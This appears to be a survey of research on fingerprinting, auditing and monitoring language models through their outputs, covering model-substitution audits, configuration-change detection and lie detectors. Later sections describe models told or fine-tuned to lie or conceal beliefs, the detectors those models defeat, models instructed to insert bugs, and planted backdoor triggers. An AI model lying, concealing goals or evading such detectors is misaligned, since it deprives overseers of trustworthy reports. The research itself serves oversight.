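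Two models can have similar sets of undertrained tokens without sharing weights, if they use the same tokenizer and learned from similar text. Land and Bartolo found very similar results for GPT-NeoX 20B and Pythia 6.7B, which differ in size and were trained separately, presumably because both learned from the Pile.

The same doubt applies to Land and Bartolo's test of Mistral's "medium" model, which was available only through a paid service. A leaked early version had suggested that Mistral built the model from Llama 2 70B, and the model could not repeat strings that are typically undertrained in Llama 2 models. This fits the suspicion, but a model trained from scratch with Llama 2's tokenizer might have failed in the same way.

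The exact wrong reply might be more specific to one model than the failure is, since the reply depends on the rest of the weights. But the replies are unstable. Rumbelow and Watkins saw ChatGPT answer "Followers" when asked to repeat " Smartstocks", and "406" a couple of weeks later. Some GPT-3 replies varied even at temperature 0, where the model should always choose the same token.

Even when one model descends from another, the tokenizer narrows the search for the parent only to a family. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *TokenPrint*, tried to guess the parent of one of DeepSeek's distilled models from its tokenizer family and number of weights. They picked the wrong model, because the real parent was Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model of the same size and family as the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B. A model can also have a different tokenizer from its parent. Rakuten made its 7-billion-weight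 model from one of Mistral's by adding Japanese tokens to the vocabulary and continuing the training. Rakuten's model still has one of the strangest undertrained tokens of the Mistral models, and some of the new Japanese tokens are also undertrained.

### UTF and ownership marks made of rare tokens

An owner can get stronger evidence by training the model to respond to undertrained tokens in a way no other model would. *UTF* (Cai, Yu and colleagues, 2025) joins 11 to 15 randomly chosen undertrained tokens into a secret prompt and five more into a secret reply, then fine-tunes the model on this single pair for 30 rounds. The owner can later check a suspect model by sending the prompt and looking for the reply, which requires only text access.

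Rare tokens are suited to marking a model because it has learned little about them that the new association could disturb, and later fine-tuning is unlikely to include them. Cai and colleagues marked four models, each with about 7 billion weights, and all four gave the secret reply. The marking took 6 to 26 minutes, and the mark in Llama 2's chat version survived further fine-tuning on each of four datasets. When the researchers used tokens from the whole vocabulary instead, two of the four models failed to learn the reply.

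Cai and colleagues also sent each marked model 500 random token sequences. Two models never gave the secret reply, but Llama 2 gave it to 5.6% of the sequences. Cai and colleagues treat these replies as false positives, but a false accusation would require an unmarked model to give the reply, and the test doesn't measure how often that happens. It should be extremely rare, since the reply consists of five tokens that models hardly ever write. The greater danger is that a thief could discover the mark. Someone sending random sequences to the marked Llama 2 would see the secret reply after about 18 attempts on average, and could then filter it out. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who knows the method could search for the prompt.

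UTF, short for "Under-trained Tokens as Fingerprints", is a watermark despite its name. A model's undertrained tokens result from its developers' choice of tokenizer and training text, but the model gives the secret reply only because the owner trained it to. The reply shows only that a suspect model descends from a marked copy, and anyone with the weights can make a copy with their own mark.

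## Random numbers and one-word answers from commercial services

Undertrained tokens mainly identify a model's tokenizer, which unrelated models often share. A customer who pays for a particular model needs to identify the model itself, because a provider can save money by secretly running a cheaper one, a practice researchers call model substitution. The customer sees only text, but can send the service many short requests and compare its answers with those from a trusted copy of the model.

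### Model equality testing

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treated the problem as a two-sample test, which asks whether two sets of data come from the same distribution. The auditor collects one set of texts from the service and another from a trusted copy, such as the weights Meta publishes. In the main experiment, each source received 25 fragments of Wikipedia articles and continued each one about ten times, for up to 50 tokens. The auditor counts the positions at which two continuations of the same fragment have the same token, and computes

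D = (average matches within set 1) + (average matches within set 2) − 2 × (average matches between the sets)

If two continuations from the same source match in 12 places on average, and two from different sources match in 10, D is 12 + 12 − (2 × 10) = 4. If the sources are identical, D should be close to zero. To see whether a D of 4 could be due to chance, the auditor shuffles the texts between the two sets many times and recomputes D each time. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a D of 4 or more.

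At a 5% false positive rate, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% for changes such as lower numerical precision or an added watermark. In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues then audited 31 endpoints, each of which was one provider's version of one model, for less than a dollar per audit. Eleven failed, including all four of Perplexity's, while every endpoint from Azure, Deepinfra and Together passed. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was.

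These results are more than two years old and do not show why an endpoint failed. The test can detect any difference from the reference, including harmless ones.

### Why models have favorite numbers

Later studies used one-word answers instead of paragraphs. A factual question does little to identify a model, because most models give the same correct answer. A request for a random number has no correct answer, so the reply depends on biases the model acquired in training. Ordinary training does not aim to make the possible answers equally likely.

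In *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, Ansari (2026) calculated the probabilities that open models assign to each number, rather than estimating them from repeated answers. In all 15 comparisons between a base model and its instruction-tuned version, tuning made the choice less even. The base version of Google's Gemma 3 4B chose fairly evenly among the numbers from 1 to 30. When Ansari started the tuned version's reply with "Answer: ", it gave 17 a probability that rounds to 100%.

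Tuned models share some habits, such as avoiding multiples of 10 and the ends of the range. But for ranges longer than 1 to 10, no single number was the favorite in more than 42% of the tuned cases, so a favorite can help tell models apart. Ruling out the favorite does not make the choice fair. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports a model that chose 42 in 78% of draws from 1 to 100 and, when told not to pick 42, chose 37 in 52%.

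### What 165 models answered

In July 2026, Bruckner sent ten such requests to 165 models through OpenRouter. The models had to flip a coin, name a random number from 1 to 100 and another from 1 to 10, name a random letter, word, color, animal and city, and give a favorite number and color. Bruckner asked in English, Russian, Chinese and Arabic, which made 40 combinations, and repeated each one 30 times, or 15 times for expensive models. Valid answers were one to six tokens long. The survey produced 326,047 responses and cost $34.44. It left out models that cannot answer without reasoning first.

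When asked in English for a number from 1 to 100, Qwen3-Max answered 42 all 30 times. Claude Sonnet 5 mostly answered 47 and Llama 3.3 mostly 53, while GPT-4o split its answers among 42, 37 and 57.

Entropy measures how unpredictable such answers are. If answer i has probability pᵢ, the entropy in bits is

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

The answers in Bruckner's survey were far more predictable than fair choices would be. Their median entropy was 1.00 bit, the same as a fair coin toss, and the median share of the most common answer was 71%. A fair draw from 100 numbers has an entropy of log₂ 100, or 6.64 bits, but comparing the median with that figure exaggerates the gap somewhat. The median covers all ten tasks, including coin flips, which cannot exceed 1 bit, and 30 answers can show an entropy of at most log₂ 30, or 4.9 bits, even if the model chooses fairly.

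### Jensen-Shannon divergence

To compare two models, Bruckner used the Jensen-Shannon divergence. For answer distributions P and Q, let M be their average. The divergence is the entropy of the average minus the average of the two entropies:

JSD(P, Q) = H(M) − (H(P) + H(Q)) / 2

It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no answer in common. Suppose that two models answer as follows:

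| Answer | Model A | Model B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 47 | 50% | 0% | 25% |
| 73 | 0% | 50% | 25% |
| Entropy | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1.5 bits |

The divergence is 1.5 − (1 + 1)/2 = 0.5. This is the average information, in bits, that one answer gives about which of the two models produced it. Half the time the answer is 42, which gives no information, and half the time it is 47 or 73, which identifies the model. If both models instead used only 42 and 47, one in equal shares and the other in a 60–40 split, the divergence would be only 0.007.

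Bruckner split each model's answers into two halves. For a single request in a single language, the median divergence between halves was 0.075 when they came from the same model and 0.489 when they came from different models. The same-model figure is above zero largely because each half had at most 15 answers per request.

An auditor can therefore accept a provider's claim if the average divergence from a trusted reference is below some threshold. With all 40 combinations, the equal error rate was 7.3%. It rose to 10.6% with eight combinations, or about 120 queries, and to 23.3% with one. Even 7.3% is too high to justify accusing a provider on this test alone. If 50 of 1,000 endpoints ran a substitute, the test would flag about 46 of them, along with about 69 that ran the advertised model. The real detection rate might also be lower, because the substitutes in these trials were chosen arbitrarily,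 and a dishonest provider would probably choose one closely related to the advertised model.

### Families and providers

Bruckner also guessed each model's family by assigning it to the family of the model with the most similar answers. The guess was right for 59.5% of models, compared with 18.4% by chance. All the models assigned to the GLM family belonged to it, but only half of those assigned to the Qwen family did. The method worked only for close neighbors, since dividing all the models into 19 groups by similarity hardly reproduced the documented families. Further training can also hide a model's descent. Nvidia's Nemotron Super 49B descends from Llama 3.3, but its answers were closer to those of Qwen models than to those of any Llama model.

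Palmyra X5 is a model that the company Writer markets as its own work, without saying whether it started from another developer's model. Palmyra X5's answers matched those of an open Qwen3 model with 235 billion weights as closely as two halves of a single model's answers typically match each other. In a later study with different questions, each of these two models was the other's nearest match. This similarity does not prove that Writer built Palmyra X5 from the Qwen3 model.

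Bruckner had enough answers to compare two or more providers for 31 models, which gave 34 pairs of providers. The median divergence between providers of the same model was 0.227, compared with 0.140 between halves of one model's answers and 0.463 between different models. Ten pairs were above the 5th percentile of the divergences between different models, meaning that they differed more than the most similar 5% of distinct models. Bruckner describes these ten as differing more than two distinct models typically do, but that is true only of extreme pairs, such as Llama 3.2 3B at Cloudflare and at Parasail, which had a divergence of 0.716. Even GPT-4 had a divergence of 0.392 between Microsoft's Azure and OpenAI's own service.

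### Forty questions

In *Forty Questions*, Parikh (2026) tests which model an endpoint most resembles, using 96 requests from an earlier survey of 105 models, *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026). One request is "Name a poet. Reply with one word only." Nearly all the models agree on many of these requests. Asked for a tree, they said "oak" 95% of the time, and even "Pick a word" produced "serendipity" in 46% of answers. Word frequency does not explain such favorites, since "carrot" made up 92% of the vegetables named and "potato", a more common word, less than 1%.

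An answer that every model gives does not help to identify one. The useful answers are those in which a model repeatedly departs from the rest, for example by naming "petrichor" as a smell when the most common answer is "lavender". Parikh stored eight answers per question from each of 94 models. To identify an endpoint, the auditor gives every model a score and picks the highest:

score = Σ log [ (n + 0.1) / (N + 0.1 V) ]

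The sum runs over the endpoint's answers. N is the number of stored answers the model has for that question, n is how many of those match the endpoint's answer, and V is one more than the number of different answers across all models. If the endpoint returns "petrichor", V is 20, and N is 8 for two models, a model that gave this answer five times gets a fraction of 5.1/10, and one that never gave it gets 0.1/10. This single answer therefore makes the first model 51 times as likely as the second. The added 0.1 prevents one unfamiliar answer from ruling out a model.

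Parikh tested the method on answers left out of the stored profiles. Guessing would identify the exact model 1.1% of the time.

| Questions | Correct with one answer each | Correct with two answers each |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 28.1% | 41.5% |
| 10 | 54.5% | 68.0% |
| 20 | 78.2% | 90.7% |
| 40 | 92.5% | 96.9% |
| 96 | 98.4% | 98.7% |

The scoring accounts for much of this accuracy. In a test using the 66 questions that every model had answered eight times, one answer to each of 40 questions identified the right model 92% of the time with this score, but only 65% with the Jensen-Shannon divergence. One answer per question is not enough to estimate a distribution, but it can be likely under one model's profile and unlikely under another's.

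In a blinded test on a second host, DeepInfra, Parikh identified all ten models, although ten successes are compatible with a true success rate as low as 69%. DeepInfra may also have supplied some of the profile answers, since OpenRouter routes requests to it. For 14 models retested on a later day, two answers to each of 31 questions gave 98% accuracy. Adding "You are a helpful assistant." as a system prompt reduced this to 89%, and a made-up persona reduced it to 86%. Using four answers per question raised these figures to 94% and 91%. Providers can also use system prompts to disguise a model.

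### Comparing the error rates

| | Gao and colleagues | Bruckner | Parikh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | Continue a paragraph | Make a random or favorite choice | Name one member of a category |
| Queries per check | 250 | Up to 600 | 40 |
| What the test decides | Whether two sources differ at all | Whether an endpoint is close enough to the named model | Which of 94 models is closest |
| Errors | 22.6% of changes missed in the median case, at 5% false positives | 7.3% of each kind | 7.5% misidentified |

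Parikh's test needs far fewer queries than Bruckner's for a similar error rate, but the two rates measure different things. Parikh's test is closed-set, so its error rate applies only when the true model is one of the 94. Bruckner's test can reject a claim without identifying the real model. Parikh's test is also, by design, insensitive to small changes in a model, since a slightly degraded copy usually still resembles the original more than any other model.

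### Innocent reasons for a mismatch

Providers often quantize a model, which means storing its weights with fewer bits so that it runs on cheaper hardware. This changes the logits slightly and can reverse a close choice between two answers. Customers may object if the provider does not disclose the quantization, but the underlying model is still the one they asked for.

Different hardware and software also round numbers differently. Ansari ran the same weights on two machines with different chips, software and 16-bit number formats, and the most likely number was the same in 96.2% of 3,715 comparisons. Such differences should rarely change a model's most likely answer, though quantization to 4 bits alters a model more. A single endpoint's answers can also vary, because servers process requests in batches and the batch size affects the rounding. According to a paper accompanying code from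 Thinking Machines Lab, quoted by Willison (2025), services answer inconsistently mainly because their load, and hence the batch size, changes.

A provider may also update or repair its system without telling customers. In *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026) repeatedly sampled endpoints to look for changes. They detected one at Parasail in December 2025, and the company confirmed that a machine had failed and it had switched hardware providers. Software faults may also cause changes. In *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, the developer of the Kimi models says it tests outside hosts with long mathematics problems because short tests can miss errors in a server's cache.

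Hidden system prompts cause especially many false alarms. In *AgentProv*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) changed only the system prompt of five small models. Model equality testing wrongly rejected three of the five when the prompt was a single space, and 10 of 15 cases across three different prompts. Wang and colleagues also found that 44% of 75 OpenRouter endpoints departed from the model's official chat template. They propose comparing which software tool a model picks from several equivalent ones, because a short system prompt rarely changes that choice. This test wrongly rejected one of the 15 cases.

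A sensitive enough test can distinguish almost any two providers of the same open model. In *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026) distinguished 14 of 15 pairs of such providers by requesting random numbers and strings. They attribute the differences to quantization and low-level software. Using such a test to identify a model's exact configuration is different from testing whether a provider has substituted another model.

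### Four mismatches on OpenRouter

In October 2026, Parikh audited 96 OpenRouter endpoints advertised as serving 13 open models, and asked each one all 96 questions four times. The audit cost $7.20. Ninety-two endpoints most resembled their advertised model. Parikh also compared each endpoint with other providers of the same model, and 22 differed significantly from them. Eighteen of those 22 still matched the advertised model, so an equality test alone would have flagged many endpoints that were probably serving the right model.

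To investigate the four mismatches, Parikh repeated the audit on a later day and again with a custom system prompt, which on many services replaces the provider's. Parikh also checked whether providers billed for more input tokens than others counted for the same message, which would suggest added text or a different tokenizer. Extra tokens alone do not indicate substitution, since 15 of the 19 endpoints that billed for them matched their claimed model. A normal bill doesn't rule out hidden text. GPT-5 correctly gave the current date even though OpenRouter had billed only for the question's 11 tokens.

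| Claimed model | Closest match in the audit | Rank of claimed model among 94 | Extra input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | Gemma 4 31B | 91 | 3 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | Mistral Small 2603 | 5 | 12 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Kimi K2 | 2 | 19 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Qwen 3.8 27B | 4 | 79 |

The Kimi endpoint was probably running the right model, Kimi K2.5, but with reasoning turned off. Its extra tokens almost disappeared when Parikh supplied a system prompt, but its answers still matched those of Kimi K2, an older model that doesn't reason before answering. Parikh then turned reasoning off at other providers of Kimi K2.5, and the three that returned usable answers also matched Kimi K2. One-word answers can't rule out that the endpoint was running the older model.

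The Maverick endpoint is a much clearer case of substitution. Asked three times who made it, it answered twice that it was Gemma 4 from Google. A model's account of itself is weak evidence, but the token counts also matched Gemma 4. OpenRouter billed three test messages at 20, 43 and 24 input tokens, the same as for Gemma 4 at other providers, while Maverick's tokenizer gives 15, 40 and 21. On the day of the audit, when OpenRouter was left to choose the provider, four of ten requests for Maverick had this endpoint's token counts. The provider replied that it was serving Meta's official release and did not address the token counts. OpenRouter reproduced the counts, and by October 20 the endpoint was no longer listed.

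The other two cases remain unresolved. Mistral itself runs the Mistral endpoint, and may have served a newer release under the old name or added a short prompt to the correct model. The DeepSeek endpoint produced much longer reasoning than its peers, including a line about being trained by Google. But its token counts fit DeepSeek's tokenizer, and its closest match changed from a Qwen model to a Grok model on a later day. Even if Kimi, Mistral and DeepSeek were all false alarms, the audit would have wrongly flagged only 3 of 95 endpoints that served the advertised model. Parikh used 384 queries per endpoint for this audit, almost ten times as many as in the 40-question test.

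### Unofficial resellers and partial substitution

Substitution appears to be much more common among unofficial resellers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied services that sell access to leading models in places where the developers do not offer it. The researchers tested 24 endpoints from three such services with the identification tool LLMmap, and 11 failed. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% on medical questions through the official service and about 37% through the resellers. The researchers say that a match with another model is evidence of substitution but not proof, and that a drop in performance alone doesn't identify the cause.

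A provider might also send only some requests to a cheaper model. Zhang, Zhang and Qin simulated this by mixing answers from 17 models on OpenRouter. When 30% of answers came from the substitute, 80 queries were enough to detect the mixture 85% of the time, with a false positive rate of 1.7%. That rate covers only the 218 of 272 model pairs that differed enough for the method to work. The excluded pairs included closely related models, which may be the most attractive substitutes for a provider.

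## Random bit sequences and changes to a model's configuration

A provider that serves the advertised model can still change its settings or edit its weights. Richardeau and colleagues designed FLIPS (ICML 2026) so that a regulator could recognize the exact instance it had audited, including its settings. The regulator would keep a database of audited instances and compare each deployed model with it. If the model matches an entry, the earlier audit results apply; otherwise, it needs a new audit.

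### From words to bits to statistics

In FLIPS, the examiner uses a single prompt to request 500 symbols drawn at random from a set of two, such as "car" and "sun", and includes a 30-symbol example. The examiner turns every "car" into 0 and every "sun" into 1, then computes 57 statistics for the sequence. Of these, 31 come from a test suite that NIST, the US standards agency, publishes for random-number generators. Another 19 measure how a bit depends on the bits before it, six describe the start and end of the sequence, and one is its length.

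Two of the statistics are easy to compute by hand. The frequency test checks whether zeros and ones are about equally common, and the runs test counts the unbroken blocks of identical bits. Suppose that a model's answer begins with these 20 bits:

0 1 0 1 1 0 1 0 0 1 0 1 1 0 1 0 1 0 0 1

The sequence has ten ones and ten zeros. The frequency statistic is the number of ones minus the number of zeros, divided by the square root of the length, so it is (10 − 10)/√20 = 0. But the sequence has 16 runs, because the bit changes at 15 of the 19 places where it could. A fair coin would change at 9.5 of them on average, and at 15 or more only about 1% of the time. This model alternates too often, while another might alternate at the right rate but write too many ones, so the two statistics together separate the models better than either does alone.

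A classifier learns what is typical of each instance from about 300 of its sequences. Given a new sequence, it estimates how likely each known instance is to have produced it. The examiner sends the prompt several times and adds up the logarithms of these estimates, so weak evidence accumulates. If each answer makes one instance twice as likely as another, ten independent answers make it 1,024 times as likely. The classifier uses the total to choose the underlying model, and a second classifier then chooses among that model's instances.

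### Why instances write different sequences

If a model gave both words the same probability at every step, every choice would be random, and the sequences of all such models would look alike. Richardeau and colleagues used the token probabilities of open models to count the steps at which neither word was more than twice as probable as the other. For most pairs of words, these made up fewer than a quarter of the steps. At the other steps, one word was clearly more probable. The probabilities depended on the model's weights, its system prompt and what it had already written, so changing any of these can change the pattern.

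The temperature determines how often the sampler picks the less likely word. If a model favors "car" by 70% to 30% at temperature 1, the split becomes about 89% to 11% at temperature 0.4. A factor of two is a low threshold for counting a word as the model's choice, because a 70–30 split meets it even though the sampler would still pick the other word three times in ten at temperature 1.

But poor randomness does not fully explain how the classifier identifies instances. When the two symbols were the digits 0 and 1, the sequences passed the NIST tests 74% of the time, compared with 46% for other pairs, perhaps because binary strings are common in training text. Yet the classifier identified instances about as well from the digits (75.5%) as from the other pairs (76.1%). Across the 237 instances, the randomness of the sequences also had almost no correlation with how easily the classifier identified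 their source. The classifier presumably uses regularities that are too small or too unusual for standard tests to detect.

### Accuracy on known instances

Richardeau and colleagues built their 237 instances from 25 open models. They ran each model at four temperatures without a system prompt, and at temperature 1 with each of four system prompts. For four of the models they added versions with the weights stored in 4 or 8 bits, and for five they added a version whose weights someone had edited to remove its safety refusals.

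Random guessing would identify the right instance 0.4% of the time. FLIPS identified it 60.1% of the time with eight queries, 76.6% with 32 and 82.6% with 64. LLMmap, retrained on the same instances, never exceeded 33.4%. Its low score is unsurprising because its designers intended it to ignore small changes. The comparison also favors FLIPS somewhat, because Richardeau and colleagues optimized their own method on this benchmark but left LLMmap at its default settings.

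These figures replace much higher ones in the first version of the paper, which reported 96.2% accuracy with eight queries. Some NIST tests return no value for certain sequences, and the code had filled each gap with the average for the instance that wrote the sequence. The same average appeared in the training and test data, so it revealed which instance had written the sequence. After three outside researchers reported the error, Richardeau and colleagues found that the original method was right only 24.6% of the time without the leak. They then redesigned it, adding new statistics and more training sequences.

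Accuracy depends heavily on how an instance differs from related ones. The table shows the share of 32-query samples that FLIPS attributed to exactly the right instance.

| Instance | Correctly identified |
|---|---|
| Temperature 0.4, no system prompt | 97.7% |
| Temperature 1, no system prompt | 71.5% |
| System prompt telling the model to be an "evil trusted confidant" | 86.2% |
| System prompt saying that the user is conservative | 57.3% |
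| System prompt saying that the user is liberal | 55.0% |
| Weights in 4 bits (temperature 1, no system prompt) | 86.6% |
| Weights in 8 bits (temperature 1, no system prompt) | 60.7% |
| Refusals removed | 75.4% |

A low temperature makes an instance easy to recognize because the sampler adds little noise. Storing the weights in 4 bits changes them more than storing them in 8 bits does, so the 4-bit version is easier to distinguish from the original. The two political prompts differ by only one word, and neither is related to random symbols. The result for removed refusals is more striking, because a request to list two words gives a model nothing to refuse, yet the edit still changes the sequences enough for FLIPS to recognize the altered version three times out of four.

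Most of FLIPS's errors are confusions between instances of the same model. It misidentified the system prompt in 16.8% of samples but almost never the underlying model.

### Instances that nobody has audited

All of these results are closed-set, so they assume that the deployed instance is already in the database. A tampered model usually won't be, because there is no limit to the possible system prompts or ways to fine-tune a model. A closed-set test may mistake the altered version for the approved original, so the regulator needs an open-set test to detect tampering.

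Such a test has to be trained without examples of real unknown instances. Richardeau and colleagues simulated them by leaving some of the known instances out of the training data, one group at a time. They recorded features of the classifier's output on the missing instances, such as the best candidate's lead over the second best, and trained a second classifier on these records to estimate whether an instance is unknown. They set its threshold to flag half of the simulated unknowns. On instances absent from all the earlier steps, it flagged only 41.1% of the samples, and 22.9% of all its flags were correct.

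Unknown instances are hard to detect mainly because most have a close relative in the database. In 90.9% of the samples from unknown instances, the classifier's best match differed from the true instance in one respect, such as the system prompt. When Richardeau and colleagues removed these close relatives from the database, the AUC for detecting unknown instances rose from 0.69 to 0.85. FLIPS is thus better at detecting an unfamiliar model than an altered version of a familiar one, which is what tampering usually produces.

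### How many alarms would be false

The published figures imply a false alarm rate. Unknown instances supplied 9.6% of the samples, so 10,000 samples would include 960 from unknown instances and 9,040 from known ones.

1. The test flags 41.1% of the 960, which is about 395 correct alarms.
2. These are 22.9% of all alarms, so there are about 395 / 0.229 ≈ 1,723 alarms in total.
3. The other 1,328 or so are false, and 1,328 / 9,040 ≈ 14.7%.

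The test therefore wrongly flags about 15% of the samples from known, unaltered instances. How much an alarm is worth depends on how common altered instances are. If π is their share, r the detection rate and f the false alarm rate, the share of alarms that are correct is

precision = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π))

In the experiment, π was almost 10%. Suppose only 1% of deployed instances are unknown, and r and f stay the same. Of 10,000 samples, 100 come from unknown instances, and the test flags 41 of them. It also flags about 1,455 of the other 9,900, so fewer than 3% of the alarms are correct. For half of them to be correct, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.4%, roughly a thirty-fifth of its present value, without r falling.

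Such a test could still help a regulator decide what to audit first. In this example, re-auditing every flagged instance would cover 15% of all instances and find 41% of the unknown ones, whereas re-auditing the same number at random would find 15%. But a flag from this test would be very weak grounds for accusing an operator.

A regulator who knows which instance an operator is supposed to be running could also treat a match to any other instance as an alarm. This would catch more alterations but add false alarms, because FLIPS misidentifies about 23% of samples even when every instance is in the database. Richardeau and colleagues also assume that the operator is honest and won't send their queries to a different model after recognizing them. They compare FLIPS to a license plate, which is useful even though criminals can forge one.

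### Tests that ignore small changes and tests that notice them

TRAP and RAFP prompts are most useful to an owner looking for stolen copies of a model if the prompts still work after someone adds a system prompt or fine-tunes the model. Someone who depends on a service instead wants a test that detects any change. Detecting a change is easier than the problem FLIPS addresses, because the examiner only has to compare the service with its own past behavior and doesn't need a database of possible alterations.

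*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) uses only the letter "x" as its prompt. The examiner requests one token of output and the log-probabilities of the most likely candidates for it. These fluctuate slightly between identical requests, so the examiner averages them over several requests and tests whether the averages have shifted. Fine-tuning usually alters all of a model's weights, so it affects the response to "x" even though the prompt is unrelated to the change.

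Chauvin and colleagues made 290 altered versions of five small open models, some changed by as little as one step of fine-tuning. Their test, which uses a one-letter prompt, reached an AUC of 0.915, compared with 0.670 for model equality testing. At GPT-4.1's prices, a year of hourly checks would cost $0.14 with their test and $146 with model equality testing. Changes made with LoRA were much harder to detect because they move the weights less. The test needs log-probabilities, which only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter supplied.

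Over more than four months, Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 commercial endpoints and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. They asked several providers about earlier suspected changes. Two did not reply, and two said they could not share details. The test does not show what changed, so a suspected change could be a new version of the model or just new hardware.

A follow-up, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026), detects changes from text output alone. It uses prompts for which two tokens are tied as the most probable first token. Suppose both have a logit of 5.00 and a small change to the model raises one to 5.01. At temperature 1, that token's probability relative to the other rises only from 50% to 50.25%, but at temperature 0.001 it rises to more than 99.99%. A change too small to notice under ordinary settings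 can therefore make a service that varied between two answers give the same one almost every time. Without a tie, a low temperature hides small changes, because the model almost always picks the same token before and after.

Exact ties are fairly common in practice because of rounding and small variations in the computation, though in theory they should almost never happen. To find them, the examiner sends very short random prompts three times each at temperature 0 and keeps those that produce more than one answer. Later the examiner repeats these prompts and checks whether the answers still vary. A single prompt is not enough, because three draws will all agree a quarter of the time even if the tie is intact. The chance of this happening for all of five independent prompts is about one in a thousand.

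With five prompts and three answers to each, Chauvin and colleagues detected small changes to nine open models with an AUC of 0.90, and a single step of fine-tuning with an AUC of 0.87. At the same cost, the best competing text-only test reached 0.61. They found suitable prompts for at least 73% of 131 commercial endpoints. In a separate trial, they monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and saw lasting changes in eight. Together AI's public log records one of these changes, in which the company redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion weights to a newer one with 14 billion.

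### Lie detection by unrelated questions

Researchers used nonsense to detect lies before anyone used it to monitor a model's settings. *How to Catch an AI Liar* (Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues, 2023) counts a false answer as a lie if the model answers the same question correctly under normal conditions. Its detector uses 48 fixed yes-or-no questions unrelated to the suspected lie. The examiner adds one question to the conversation, records the answer, and restores the conversation before asking the next. A simple classifier, trained on true and false answers from GPT-3.5, then estimates from the replies whether the model lied.

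Some of the questions are about lying, and others are about plain facts. Another 14 are ambiguous or meaningless, such as a request to choose randomly between yes and no, a sentence in an invented language, and "Knowing that morning breeze is purple, are swift idea quakes green?" Pacchiardi and colleagues included these because even a skilled liar would not know which answer looks honest. They also tested a detector that used only these 14 questions. The table gives its AUC in several settings, first with only the yes-or-no answers, then with the probabilities of yes and no.

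| What the detector had to recognize | Answers only | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| New lies from GPT-3.5 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Lies about one topic only | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Lies told to reach a goal in a role-play | 0.62 | 0.81 |
| Agreement with a user's wrong suggestion | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| Lies from other models told to lie | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Lies from models fine-tuned to lie | 0.85 | 0.92 |

The classifier was trained only on GPT-3.5, so its success with other models was unexpected, and Pacchiardi and colleagues could not explain it. Further tests suggest that it responds more to a model's general tendency to lie than to a particular lie. When the researchers replaced an honest model's correct answers with false ones, the classifier still rated the model as honest. When they told a model to lie but gave it no question to lie about, the classifier rated it as lying. Like FLIPS, the classifier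 detects the state that a model's instructions or training have put it in.

*Predicting the Performance of Black-box Language Models with Follow-up Queries* (Sam, Finzi and Kolter, 2025) used a similar method to look for changes in configuration. Sam and colleagues asked about 50 questions after each answer, such as whether the model could explain it, and trained a classifier on the probability that the model would reply "yes". In 87% to 93% of cases, the classifier correctly distinguished GPT models with helpful system prompts from those told to answer wrongly. For models told to insert bugs into code, the figures were 99% and 100%. But it could hardly detect the addition of "You are a helpful and cautious assistant" (54%, where guessing gives 50%). Sam and colleagues consider this an advantage, because harmless prompts don't cause false alarms. In a related task, they used the replies to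 predict whether a model's answers were correct, and found that unrelated text could replace the questions, though it generally worked less well.

Later tests of lie detection were less encouraging. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, retrained the unrelated-questions detector for each of 31 open models and found that it worked well on models told to lie, and better on more capable ones. They then trained 13 models to conceal something specific, such as a belief about the user's gender, and checked that the belief appeared in the models' written reasoning. On these models, the detector's balanced accuracy (the average of its success rates on lies and on honest answers) fell from 0.85 to 0.50, which is no better than guessing. The AUC fell from 0.93 to 0.62, still slightly above chance.

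This seems to contradict the earlier success with fine-tuned models. One difference is that Pacchiardi and colleagues trained their models to lie in answer to every question, whereas Cooney and colleagues' models lied only about what they were hiding. Fine-tuning is probably not the main problem, since the detector also did poorly when a system prompt alone instructed a model to conceal the user's gender.

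Detectors that read a model's internal activations also have problems. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026), all eight such detectors from earlier work failed at least one of three tests that separate truth from something that usually accompanies it. One test paired a correct sum in the wrong kind of brackets with an incorrect sum in the brackets the user had asked for. Many of the detectors had learned to recognize properties such as obedience to instructions or the probability of an answer, instead of truth. Von Klinski and colleagues trained a new detector partly on answers that conflicted with instructions, and it passed all three tests.

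## Bare chat templates, leaked training data and planted triggers

Even a request for random words or bits specifies what the model should produce. An examiner who controls the exact token sequence can omit the request and send only the markers that open a user's turn. The model then writes a user message, which often resembles the data its developers used to train it as an assistant. If someone planted a backdoor in the model, the message may contain the trigger.

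### Why a model writes the user's message

Normally the chat software adds all the markers around a user's message, and the model continues from the start of the assistant's turn. But the model can continue a sequence from any point. If the sequence stops right after the user's turn opens, the model will most likely write a user's message, because that is what followed those markers in training.

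In *Magpie*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) used this to produce training data cheaply. Meta had released the weights of Llama 3 Instruct but not the data from its post-training, the stages after pretraining in which developers teach a model to follow instructions. The researchers gave the model only the opening markers and let it write until it produced the token that ends a turn. They then sent the message back to the model in the normal way and recorded its answer. They repeated this with two sizes of the model and collected 4 million messages with answers. More than half of the messages from the larger model (70 billion weights) were requests for information. When they fine-tuned the base version of Llama 3 8B on such pairs, it performed about as well on some tasks as Meta's own instruction-tuned version, which had learned from more than 10 million examples.

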